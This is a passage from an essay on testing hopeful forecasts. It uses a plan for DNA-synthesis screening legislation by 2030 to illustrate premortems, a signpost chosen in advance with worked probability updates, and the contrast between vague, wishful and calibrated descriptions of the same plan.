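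Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers can curb overconfidence* describes a method that may be better in this respect. Researchers asked people to list what they did not know before rating their confidence in their answers to general knowledge questions. As the researchers had predicted, this reduced confidence only on subjects where people had been overconfident. A planner could add this step to her premortem, though a plan for 2030 is very different from a general knowledge quiz.

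A premortem should usually change an estimate or add a task to the plan. A team can blame Congress for the imagined failure and feel rigorous, yet learn nothing and keep the same plan. A planner who realizes that she forgot foreign providers, by contrast, might cut her estimate for the institutional step from 70% to 50%, which would lower the chance that the whole plan succeeds from 38% to 27%.

### A sign chosen in advance

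Monrad and colleagues say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped. Few campaigners admit this about their own cause. But their post does not name a finding that would make them do it, so they could easily put off the decision each time something went wrong.

They could choose a sign now and calculate how it would change their estimates. For the 60% chance that Congress passes the law by 2030, the sign could be a committee in either chamber approving a bill by the end of 2027. That might have a 50% chance of happening if the law is going to pass, and only a 10% chance if it isn't. If no committee has approved a bill by then, the chance of the law falls from 60% to about 45%, and the chance that screening works from 38% to 29%. If one has, the chance of the law rises to about 88%, and the chance that screening works to 56%. A sign that would lower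 their hope if it appeared has to raise it at least a little if it doesn't, so people who expect to be encouraged whatever happens have decided what to believe before seeing the evidence.

A wishful thinker may choose a sign that is almost certain not to appear, such as every company in the country refusing to screen. She may also choose a sensible sign and then explain it away, perhaps by pointing to an election that year. It helps to tell somebody else the sign, the new figure and the date. Some evidence suggests that commitments like this work. In an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, published in 1992, people were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing product if they had set minimum targets for it beforehand.

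### What the hope changes

The last test is to imagine losing the hope and see what else would change. A health official who believed screening was bound to fail might spend more on vaccines and preparing hospitals. Gronvall wants more spending on both anyway, because screening is only one tool and cannot stop a natural pandemic. If the official is holding back that money because she hopes screening will work, she should ask whether a 38% chance justifies holding it back. Clara made the mistake of relying on hope in this way when she turned down the shelter.

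The easiest way to fake this test is to answer "I would do the same anyway". Nobody can check that answer by introspection, but she can compare it with her budget. If spending on vaccines fell in the month when the White House announced its policy, she was probably relying on the hope more than she thought. The test can also reassure her, because she may find that without the hope she would stop attending meetings about the law, even though her help is worth giving at the odds she accepts. In that case, the hope is working as Pettit says it should. There is little direct evidence that asking this question improves people's judgement, but it can reveal a cancelled precaution while there is still time to restore it.

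### Three descriptions of one plan

Ana, Clara and a new colleague, Felix, all hope that the plan will work, including the second route that needs the same law.

Felix says he hopes that screening will make the world safer and that everyone will work together. He may be right, but he has given no date or odds, and nothing that could happen in 2030 would prove him wrong.

Clara gives a date and many probabilities. She says that the software is 90% ready, the law is likely and enforcement is even more likely. She averages the three figures to get 73%, adds the second route's 25%, and concludes that the plan is 98% certain to work. She cites the White House policy as proof that the hard part is over. Her inputs are the same as Ana's, but she has combined them in the way that suits her and treated a rule for people with federal money as if it were a law for everyone.

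Ana puts the chance that testers will fail in at least 90 of 100 attempts in 2030 at about 47%, with a wide margin of error. Both routes depend on a law that Congress has not passed, and she is still working on it because most of her hope depends on it. NIST has been given work but may not have the money to do it, and nobody is responsible yet for securing benchtop machines. Ana will lower her estimate if no committee has approved a bill by the end of 2027. In the meantime, she wants the hospitals to prepare in case screening fails.

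### What the tests leave open

These tests suit hopes that depend on a plan. A woman adrift in a lifeboat has no more steps to list and nobody to assign them to, so applying most of the tests to her would just be unkind.

No one has shown that people who use all eight tests judge catastrophic risks better. Researchers have studied some of the tests one at a time, mostly on students and over short periods. Someone could pass every test honestly and still be wrong about the law, the software or both.

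The tests also don't determine how much to hope. Ben could accept all of Ana's figures, and the same sign for 2027, and still despair. Whether Ana should think about the 47% every morning or only when the law comes up for a vote depends on how much hoping helps her and how much it interferes with the rest of her life.
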